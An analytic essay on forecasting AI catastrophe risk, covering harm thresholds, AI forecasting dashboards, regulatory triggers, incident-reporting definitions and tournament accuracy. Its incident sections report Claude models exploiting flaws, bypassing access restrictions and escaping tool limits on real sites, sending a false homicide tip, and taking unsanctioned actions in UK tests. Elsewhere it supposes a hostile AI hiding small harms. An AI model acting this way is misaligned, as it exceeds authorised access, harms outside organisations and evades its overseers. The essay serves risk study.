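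The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI forecasters can distinguish conditional questions from causal ones, using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, so they can observe the decision's causal effect directly. Alexander thinks the gap in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in the game and in the real world. If so, the experiment would show how far to trust a forecaster's causal answers in general, but not which common causes the forecaster had overlooked in a question about epidemics.

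## AI incidents and graded levels of harm

It could take centuries to tell whether a forecast about epidemics that kill 100,000 people was right. Laboratory leaks, small outbreaks and foiled attacks are much more common, so question writers can ask about the same kind of harm at several levels of severity. Forecasters learn the answers for the lowest levels within a year or two and use them to revise their estimates for the higher ones.

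### How one threshold informs the next

Suppose a series of questions about AI incidents uses five death thresholds, each 100 times the last: 8, 800, 80,000, 8 million and 800 million, which is about a tenth of humanity. An incident that reaches one threshold has also reached every lower one. The chance that an incident with at least eight deaths becomes a catastrophe with at least 800 million is therefore the product of four chances, each the chance that an incident that has reached one threshold also reaches the next.

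An optimist thinks that one incident in ten reaches the next threshold, and a pessimist thinks that one in three does. If those ratios hold at every step, the optimist puts the chance of going all the way at 1 in 10,000 and the pessimist at 1 in 81. Now suppose that 20 incidents kill at least eight people, and six of them kill at least 800. The record favours the pessimist by

((1/3) / (1/10))⁶ × ((2/3) / (9/10))¹⁴ ≈ 20 to 1

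That is strong evidence, and it was available without waiting for a catastrophe, but it covers only the lowest of the four steps. If the pessimist is right about that step and the optimist is right about the other three, the chance of passing all four is 1 in 3,000. Forecasters can apply the evidence to the higher steps only by assuming that the same causes make small and large incidents grow.

### When small harms are a poor guide to large ones

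The assumption is plausible for cyberattacks, since an AI agent that can break into one company may be able to break into a thousand the same way. It is much weaker for a fatal self-driving car crash, which has little in common with an engineered pandemic. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on more than 200 real incidents and describes a variety of ways AI has caused harm. A series of thresholds should therefore cover one kind of harm, because a total for all AI incidents could rise for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

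Experts' forecasts suggest that they don't see an AI catastrophe as a larger version of an ordinary accident. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median for an AI catastrophe by then was 2%. If events arrive at a steady rate, those figures imply about 48 of the smaller events for each catastrophe, although a catastrophe's death toll is more than ten million times higher. If the ratio is the same for every tenfold increase in deaths, at least 58% of the events that kill 50 people would kill 500, a share rarely seen in accidents.

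The possible causes of the smaller event that panelists mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A blackout caused by faulty AI-written code would be weak evidence about whether an AI system might take over a power grid on purpose.

A hostile AI system might also avoid small harms until it could succeed at a large one. People would then see years without incidents whether their AI systems were safe or waiting to cause harm.

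Small harms can even make large ones less likely. Some panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any event could kill a tenth of humanity. Governments sometimes react quickly to minor incidents. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude's actions did little damage but prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

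Even the panel's lower threshold may be too high for a useful series. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event would come by 2031, assuming that it happens. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it happens gives about a 15% chance by 2031. For forecasters to learn from the series this decade, it has to start with harms well below 50 deaths.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast such harms. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models, one from each family, that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute's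 *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) adds that the system runs weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

The table compares the forecasts from 10 September for an AI catastrophe with the expert panel's medians. The last two columns show the experts' answers when they assumed the panel's slow or rapid scenario for AI progress up to 2030.

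| AI catastrophe by the end of | AIRO | Experts | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the AI models' risk estimates are higher than the median expert's, even when the expert estimate assumes rapid AI progress. Faster expected progress therefore can't explain the whole gap. The models' estimates must also be based on greater danger from advanced AI, or on danger that lasts longer.

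The models disagreed more than the median suggests. For 2050, the median was 6%, but Opus 5 answered 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra answered 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must both have answered between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a model that agreed with Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75%, even if nothing in the world had changed. AIRO chooses its models from a ranking that changes as companies release new ones, so when the median changes, readers should check whether the line-up did too. All four models also came from just two companies, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

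AIRO puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%. Its forecasts imply an annual risk of about 0.14% from then until the end of 2030, 0.29% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% for the rest of the century. Most of the forecast risk is therefore too far ahead to be scored soon. Even if no catastrophe has occurred by 2050, that result will favour the experts' 2% forecast over AIRO's 6% by only 0.98/0.94, or 1.04 to 1.

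AIRO forecasts the cumulative harm from AI-related incidents, including cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics and incidents involving misaligned AI systems. Deaths, illness or economic damage can each meet a threshold, and 100,000 deaths count the same as $220 billion in economic damage. The lower thresholds could provide a better test.

However, many small harms can add up to a large cumulative one. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost almost $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime. If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert expects losses of $31 billion in 2026, $50 billion in 2028 and $70 billion in 2031. Interpolating gives a total of about $240 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI's role in the fraud were enough to count all of it, the total would pass $220 billion without any large incident or death. The answer would mostly reflect the amount of fraud and give almost no evidence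 about whether a single AI incident could run out of control.

AIRO also has each model forecast the best score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then re-estimate the risk under different scores. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%. As with the virology exam, a high score may be correlated with greater danger without causing it.

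Suppose that scores above the median multiply the risk of a catastrophe by 1.4 on average and scores below it multiply the risk by 0.6. By the formula from the conditional trees, learning whether the score was above or below the median would remove about 1.3% of the uncertainty about a catastrophe by 2030. That is close to the 1.2% average for the interview questions that superforecasters rated, and forecasters would have the answer within six months instead of several years.

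### Whether to trust the AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's main argument for trusting the models is their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasts about real events. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, and that general models like those in AIRO are about six months behind. The improvement has been fast, as *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) analysed ForecastBench data from June 2026 and still found the best models only as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters.

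ForecastBench dates from 2024, so it can't yet show how well a model forecasts 2050. Developers can train and test forecasting only on questions that have resolved, and none of those ended in a global catastrophe. The models' forecasts also aren't independent of human experts' estimates, because the models search the web and can find them. However, an AI forecaster has no prize to lose by predicting extinction, so it need not share a human contestant's reason to answer zero.

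The factor of 1.42 is less reliable than the headline result because it depends on conditional forecasts. The AI models that the institute tested in about late 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully account for what a condition meant. The specialists Alexander interviewed thought models were still behind top superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement. A new benchmark should give better evidence on this around 2027.

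Another weakness is that the models in AIRO may underestimate the condition itself, the best score in March 2027. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. A long run of errors in the same direction is hard to explain by luck, though some specialists doubt that AI progress is unusually hard to forecast. If the models make the same mistake, the best score will probably be higher than their median of 176, and their estimate for a high score will be more relevant.

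### Forecasts as a regulatory trigger

Abaluck proposes using AI forecasts to decide when regulators step in. Many proposed rules apply only after a model has shown a dangerous ability, which may be too late. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer went ahead with its plans. Development would pause if the estimate was high enough and resume after a sustained fall.

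The scheme needs questions as precise as those on a prediction market. In Abaluck's example, forecasters suppose that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people worldwide by June 2029. Access to the model must be "a but-for or substantial contributing factor".

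Those two tests of cause can give different answers. Suppose attackers get essential help from GPT-7 but could have got the same help from a rival model. The attack would have happened without GPT-7, so the model fails the but-for test, yet it contributed substantially. Passing either test is enough under the question's wording, which makes "yes" more likely and reduces the need for investigators to work out what would have happened without the model. The condition is harder to apply because it names three safeguards, including identity checks for customers with risky biological queries, and it's unclear whether adopting two of them would meet it.

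Abaluck would first test the forecasters against humans on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and lesser security incidents. Like using a series of thresholds, this relies on frequent and rare events having shared causes, but a model could predict release dates very well and still misjudge biological attacks. He leaves the trigger level for later work, saying only that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action. AIRO's figure for a much less severe event, the death of a tenth of humanity, is 0.01%, a thousandth of that level.

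If a forecast triggers a pause that stops a model's release, nobody can score that forecast. Developers would also have a reason to hide information from the forecasters. Abaluck proposes punishing this with fines, the loss of permission to train or release models, and in some cases criminal liability.

### How the definition of catastrophe changes the answer

Some of the highest published estimates of AI risk are high in large part because they use a low threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in up to three rounds. For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over five years. A "catastrophic" outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or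 an equally grave intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by September 2030, assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards. Their average for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median for an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 was 0.3%, about a seventieth of that. Unlike the panel, the 272 were risk specialists who rated only their own fields, where they may be especially worried. The panel's threshold also requires about 800 times as many deaths, and financial losses alone cannot meet it.

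The researchers warn that small changes to their thresholds could move a risk above or below 10%. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The next level down still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. They also suspected that some items in the top level were far worse than others, since a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

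Setting deaths beside dollars shows how differently question writers weigh them:

| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, one level of cumulative harm | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Expert panel, major harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 272-expert study, catastrophe | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

A $100 billion loss counts as major harm in the panel's question and as a catastrophe in the 272-expert study. If a faulty AI system shut down payments across a continent, costing $150 billion and killing nobody, the event would qualify under both definitions. It would not reach AIRO's $220 billion threshold, and it would not be an AI catastrophe in the sense of a tenth of humanity dying.

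When a threshold includes money, the rules also have to define a loss. Technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value in January 2025 after investors noticed a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is ten times the study's threshold, but the model had harmed nobody. Shares fell because investors changed their minds about its competitors. A rule that counts property damage and the cost of restoring services, but not share prices, would avoid this problem.

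People can easily misread a forecast that combines several kinds of harm. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quotes a co-author, Michael Noetel, who describes a 10% chance of "more than one million deaths", $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The statement is accurate, but a reader who remembers only the deaths will think the experts forecast a 10% chance of more than one million deaths, which none of them did. Separate questions about deaths, financial losses and political harm would have shown how much each contributed to the 10%.

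### What an incident question must settle

Events at the lowest thresholds of harm happen often enough to score forecasts about them, and the main difficulty is counting them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes actions its Claude models took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

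IANS reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it "may have information" about a homicide. The false tip arrived on 18 July, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October. The incident would fall in the third quarter of 2026 if a forecasting question counted incidents by the date of the event, but in the fourth if it counted them by the date of public disclosure.

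Other delays are longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic announced three of them on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of model activity. In August, while gathering records to share with the evaluator METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. Those records contained the fourth case, which dated from January, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. Anyone who resolved a question about January's incidents before then would have left it out.

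Disclosure dates are easy to verify, but they partly measure how quickly companies search and publish. Event dates are closer to what people care about, and they require a waiting period, perhaps a year, before the question resolves. An organiser who wants an earlier estimate can correct for the delay:

estimated incidents = incidents reported so far / share normally reported by this point

If 40% of incidents are normally reported within three months, six reports by then suggest an eventual total of 15. This estimate leaves out incidents that nobody ever discovers.

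The rules also need to define what counts as one incident. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The title refers to these runs as a single incident. The answer to a question about whether 2026 would bring at least ten incidents could easily depend on whether they count as one or nine. Counting every run would let a single faulty test dominate the year's total, so it seems better to count runs with the same cause as one incident and report the number of runs separately.

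Deciding the cause is harder. In the four break-ins, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The break-ins required both the error and the model's actions. AIRO's catastrophe question requires AI to be the "proximate cause", and judges might disagree about whether that was the model or the people who set up the test. In the British case, the testers had enabled internet access deliberately, so the access can't be blamed on a configuration error.

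Whoever determines the cause of an incident often has an interest in the answer. Anthropic classified its own model's actions in the October report, judged that they had "minimal real-world impact", and withheld the names of the affected organisations at their request and to protect their systems. Moon (2026) described the same events in more alarming terms in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. An independent report on the British tests appeared alongside Anthropic's. Question writers should name a similarly independent body to settle cause and severity, and specify how the question resolves if that body disagrees with the developer.

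Victims can't always supply the missing information. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations in the July disclosure hadn't noticed that Claude had broken in. Outsiders have had limited success getting fuller counts from Anthropic. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the company hadn't answered his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

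### Whether more reports mean more harm

A rising number of reports may reflect more incidents, a wider search or greater openness. Anthropic said its October report was part of an effort to publish such accounts more often, so its total could rise even if its models behaved better. After finding the fourth break-in, the company widened its search from 141,000 records to about 481 million. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as severe as the four. This is fairly good evidence that the company missed few serious break-ins in those records, although it relied on its own model for the review.

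The lower the threshold for harm, the more the incident count probably depends on how hard people look, because a wider search will nearly always find another minor incident, such as a misused form or evaded limit. A question about minor incidents should therefore specify the search method in advance, for instance by having an outside reviewer examine a random sample of the same size each quarter.

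A forecasting question should also fix the number of opportunities for an incident. After these events, the UK AI Security Institute stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and Anthropic restricted some kinds of access during testing. Incidents of this type should therefore become rarer even if the models' tendencies haven't changed. A rate would reflect those tendencies better than a total. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, and researchers could compare a later model on the same tests in a sealed copy of the internet.

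Public databases handle many more reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify incidents because there are too many for people to review. The models sometimes invent details, and their severity ratings tend to cluster. Clustering is a particular problem for a series of thresholds, which depends on distinguishing moderate harm from severe harm. People would need to check at least the cases near each threshold.

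### Incident definitions in California and the European Union

Laws that require companies to report incidents could supply a steadier count. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The two laws draw the line in very different places:

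| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Any, if it results from loss of control of a model or from stolen or altered model weights | Any death or serious harm to health |
| Large-scale harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage, by certain routes | No separate threshold |
| Property and environment | Only within the $1 billion rule | Any "serious" harm |
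| Infrastructure and rights | Not listed separately | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of duties that protect fundamental rights |
| No harm yet | A model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not in the definition |

The EU definition covers harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, so it could include the death of a patient whose doctor followed a chatbot's bad advice. California's list would normally exclude that death, but it would include a model secretly disabling its developer's monitoring, even if nobody was hurt. California's definition is therefore more useful to people who worry about loss of control, because such an incident could serve as a warning before any harm occurs.

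Most of the events in Anthropic's October report would probably meet neither definition, because nobody was hurt and the damage was slight. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict zero legal reports in a year when AI agents repeatedly broke into real systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a different definition, which covers harm that AI causes to safety and rights but excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. The theft of a model would therefore not count, though it might make many later harms possible.

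The definitions may also change while a question is open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and calls on California to make sure that companies report enough detail about serious incidents. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards. A question that runs to 2030 should quote the definition in force when it opens, so that forecasters don't also have to predict changes in the law.

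Individual reports to California are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. The summary could be used to resolve a question about the number of critical safety incidents, but probably not one about a named company, or to check whether two reports described the same event.

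## What resolved near-term questions say about long-term risk estimates

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts. If the people who did best on these questions also broadly agreed with one another about 2100, that would be a reason to trust their views about it.

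### What the forecasters got wrong

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI systems reached on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI performed at gold-medal level in July 2025:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
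|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were all parts of one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Counted as a single question, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the results to be independent.

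The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own field to move fast, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. If so, insight explains less of the experts' better record on AI than it seems to.

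Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to narrowly beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation.

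The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero, and that forecast would score perfectly until a catastrophe happened. The rule's success on the resolved questions therefore doesn't support low estimates of risk.

### A correlation near zero

The study found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk. This held for several kinds of risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. A policy-maker therefore can't use the scores so far to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the AI experts' estimate of 12%.

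A real connection could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Luck in the accuracy scores shrinks any correlation with them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed it. A true correlation of 0.5 would have shown up as 0.27, which the study would very likely have detected. On these assumptions, the result is evidence against a strong link but doesn't rule out a weak one. The 30% is a guess, though, and if luck accounts for more of the variation, the study could have missed even a strong link.

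A correlation was also harder to find because the participants varied little in skill. The organisers had recruited people with good forecasting records or relevant expertise.

A score that combines subjects can also hide who forecast AI well. Someone who foresaw the progress in AI but expected cheap hydrogen would get a middling score, although only the first forecast has much to do with AI risk. Scoring the AI questions separately wouldn't help much, because their results reflect a single surprise. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including several on AI's economic effects. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction.

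Even a large number of resolved AI questions would test only part of what a risk estimate depends on. Roughly,

P(AI catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe if AI is very capable)

Questions about benchmarks and medals mainly provide evidence about the first factor. No question about a catastrophe has resolved "yes", so nobody knows whether the forecasters who were right about olympiad gold are also better at judging the second factor.

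### Questions that resolved years early

There were already signs before the tournament that AI questions tend to resolve early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. He collected forecasts of benchmark scores from several groups, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated.

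Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts, including his own as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
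| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's tests | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

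Todd's first two forecasts were higher than most people's. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He blames part of his error on thinking in percentage points. On the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who dismisses the first rise because it is only two points will notice the trend late.

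A forecasting question based on a test can quickly stop being useful. According to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI runs, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% nine months later. Even a perfect model could gain only six more points, so the test can measure little further progress. Questions meant to stay useful through 2030 therefore need much harder tests, or a rule for replacing a test once models pass it.

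Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too fast. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the starting point from 2% to 24%. The same forecasters were about right on a test of AI research tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. They later revised that figure to 75%. Todd adds that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now.

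Test scores may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google did. Someone whose estimate of catastrophic risk depends on AI running long projects unaided would be right to raise it by less than the benchmark results alone suggest.

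### Whether estimates of catastrophe moved

Most of these surprises pointed towards more capable AI sooner, which should have raised estimates of risk if anything. The obvious comparison suggests a fall. The 2022 figures come from the tournament, as the institute and Hadshar report them, and the 2026 figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel:

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | Expert panel, 2026 |
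|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5% |

The passage of time explains little of the drop for 2050. If the 2022 experts had spread their 5% evenly over the years to 2050, surviving until June 2026 would have reduced it only to about 4.4%. For 2030, more than three of the eight years had passed, which should have cut the estimate from 0.35% to about 0.2%, but the later panel answered 0.3%. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that experts became somewhat more worried about the next few years and much less worried about the decades after 2030.

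The definitions are close enough to compare because the Forecasting Research Institute asked both times about AI killing roughly a tenth of humanity within five years. A looser definition, such as a million deaths, can make estimates appear to rise instead. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports a 20% chance of a catastrophe of that kind within five years, but its headline presents this probability as the share of scientists ("one in five") who think AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

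Differences between the respondents weaken the comparison much more than differences in wording. The 2022 column comes from at most 32 AI specialists. According to the tournament's full report, 42% of its experts across all fields had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader group of 339 people from industry, academia and policy. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* survey (2025), 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

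Medians can be very sensitive to such differences. If 55% of a panel answer 5% and the rest answer 1%, the median is 5%. If only 45% of the next panel answer 5% and the rest answer 1%, the median falls to 1%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The two columns therefore can't establish that experts became less worried, and many individuals may have become more worried. The columns do suggest that four years of early resolutions did not raise estimates enough to outweigh the change of panel.

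### Three explanations for the missing rise

The questions may have carried little information about catastrophe. If so, forecasters were right not to change their risk estimates much. Most benchmark questions had a very low value of information in the conditional trees, and the best crux from the 2023 collaboration would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between sceptics and worried experts.

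The superforecasters' own answers in 2022 show how far capability news should have taken them. In a survey after the tournament, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and it more than quadrupled, to 1%, on the assumption that AGI or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. They put the chance of such AI by then at 13%. Treating these medians as one person's beliefs, the risk without it must be about 0.11%. If the surprises since 2022 had raised her probability of AGI from 13% to 50%, her estimate of extinction should have become

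0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.11% = 0.55%

That is more than double her starting estimate, so the change should show up if the same people are surveyed again. But even if she were certain about AGI, her estimate would be only 1%, a third of the AI experts' 3%. Most of that disagreement is about what very capable AI would do, which no mathematics benchmark can settle.

Another explanation is that forecasters failed to update as they had said they would. The virology exam is the clearest possible example. Experts had said that a pass would raise the risk fivefold, but a later survey of different people showed no sign of that rise. The superforecasters in Steinhardt's experiment seem to have been slow to revise even their benchmark forecasts, though the feedback was quick and clear. People may be slower still to revise estimates of extinction risk, since nobody will ever show them that they were wrong.

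Or they may have raised their estimates after the capability results and then lowered them because of other evidence, which would have to be fairly strong. Moving from 5% to 2% takes evidence that favors no catastrophe by about 2.6 to 1. If the capability surprises should have doubled the odds of a catastrophe, the other evidence must favor no catastrophe by more than 5 to 1. A few uneventful years can't be evidence that strong, since even the worried experts of 2022 expected them.

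Government action is a better candidate. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order came after the models' release, so it didn't count as a "yes", but this kind of intervention might make people less afraid of the next model. Slow adoption in the wider economy could also have reassured people.

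### Data that would separate them

All three explanations are compatible with the same pair of medians. They make different predictions about individuals who state in advance how they would react to an answer and then give a new estimate once it arrives:

| Explanation | Change the person predicted | Change just after the answer | Change a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question carried little information | Small | Small | Small, unless other news intervenes |
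| People failed to update | Large | Small | Small |
| Other evidence offset the answer | Large | Large | Small |

A survey taken only a year later can't distinguish the last two rows. A researcher could also remind a random half of the respondents of the result before asking for their estimates. If the reminder shifts their estimates by as much as they had predicted, the respondents who weren't reminded had probably missed or forgotten the result.

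It would also help to ask separately for the probability of very capable AI and the probability of catastrophe if it arrives. If better safeguards have offset faster progress, the same people should now give a higher probability for the first and a lower one for the second. If they have failed to update on capabilities, neither will have moved much.

The expert panel already asks the same people some questions more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first forecast of AI's impact, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Comparing the same people's answers on catastrophe over time would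 show whether their fear of it has risen too.

The easiest next step would be to ask the 2022 participants the original questions again. Even the answers from the 32 AI specialists could be informative, because each person's new estimate could be compared with their earlier one. If 24 of them had changed their estimates and 18 of those had raised them, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. However, not all participants recorded how each benchmark result would affect their estimates, so for many of them the new answers would show whether they had changed their estimates but not whether they had changed them as much as they should have.

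The 2026 panel can supply what is missing, because its members have already estimated the risk under both slow and rapid progress up to 2030. If progress is rapid, the institute can compare each panelist's 2030 estimate with the one they gave for that scenario in 2026, and ask those whose estimates stayed lower than they had predicted what changed their minds.

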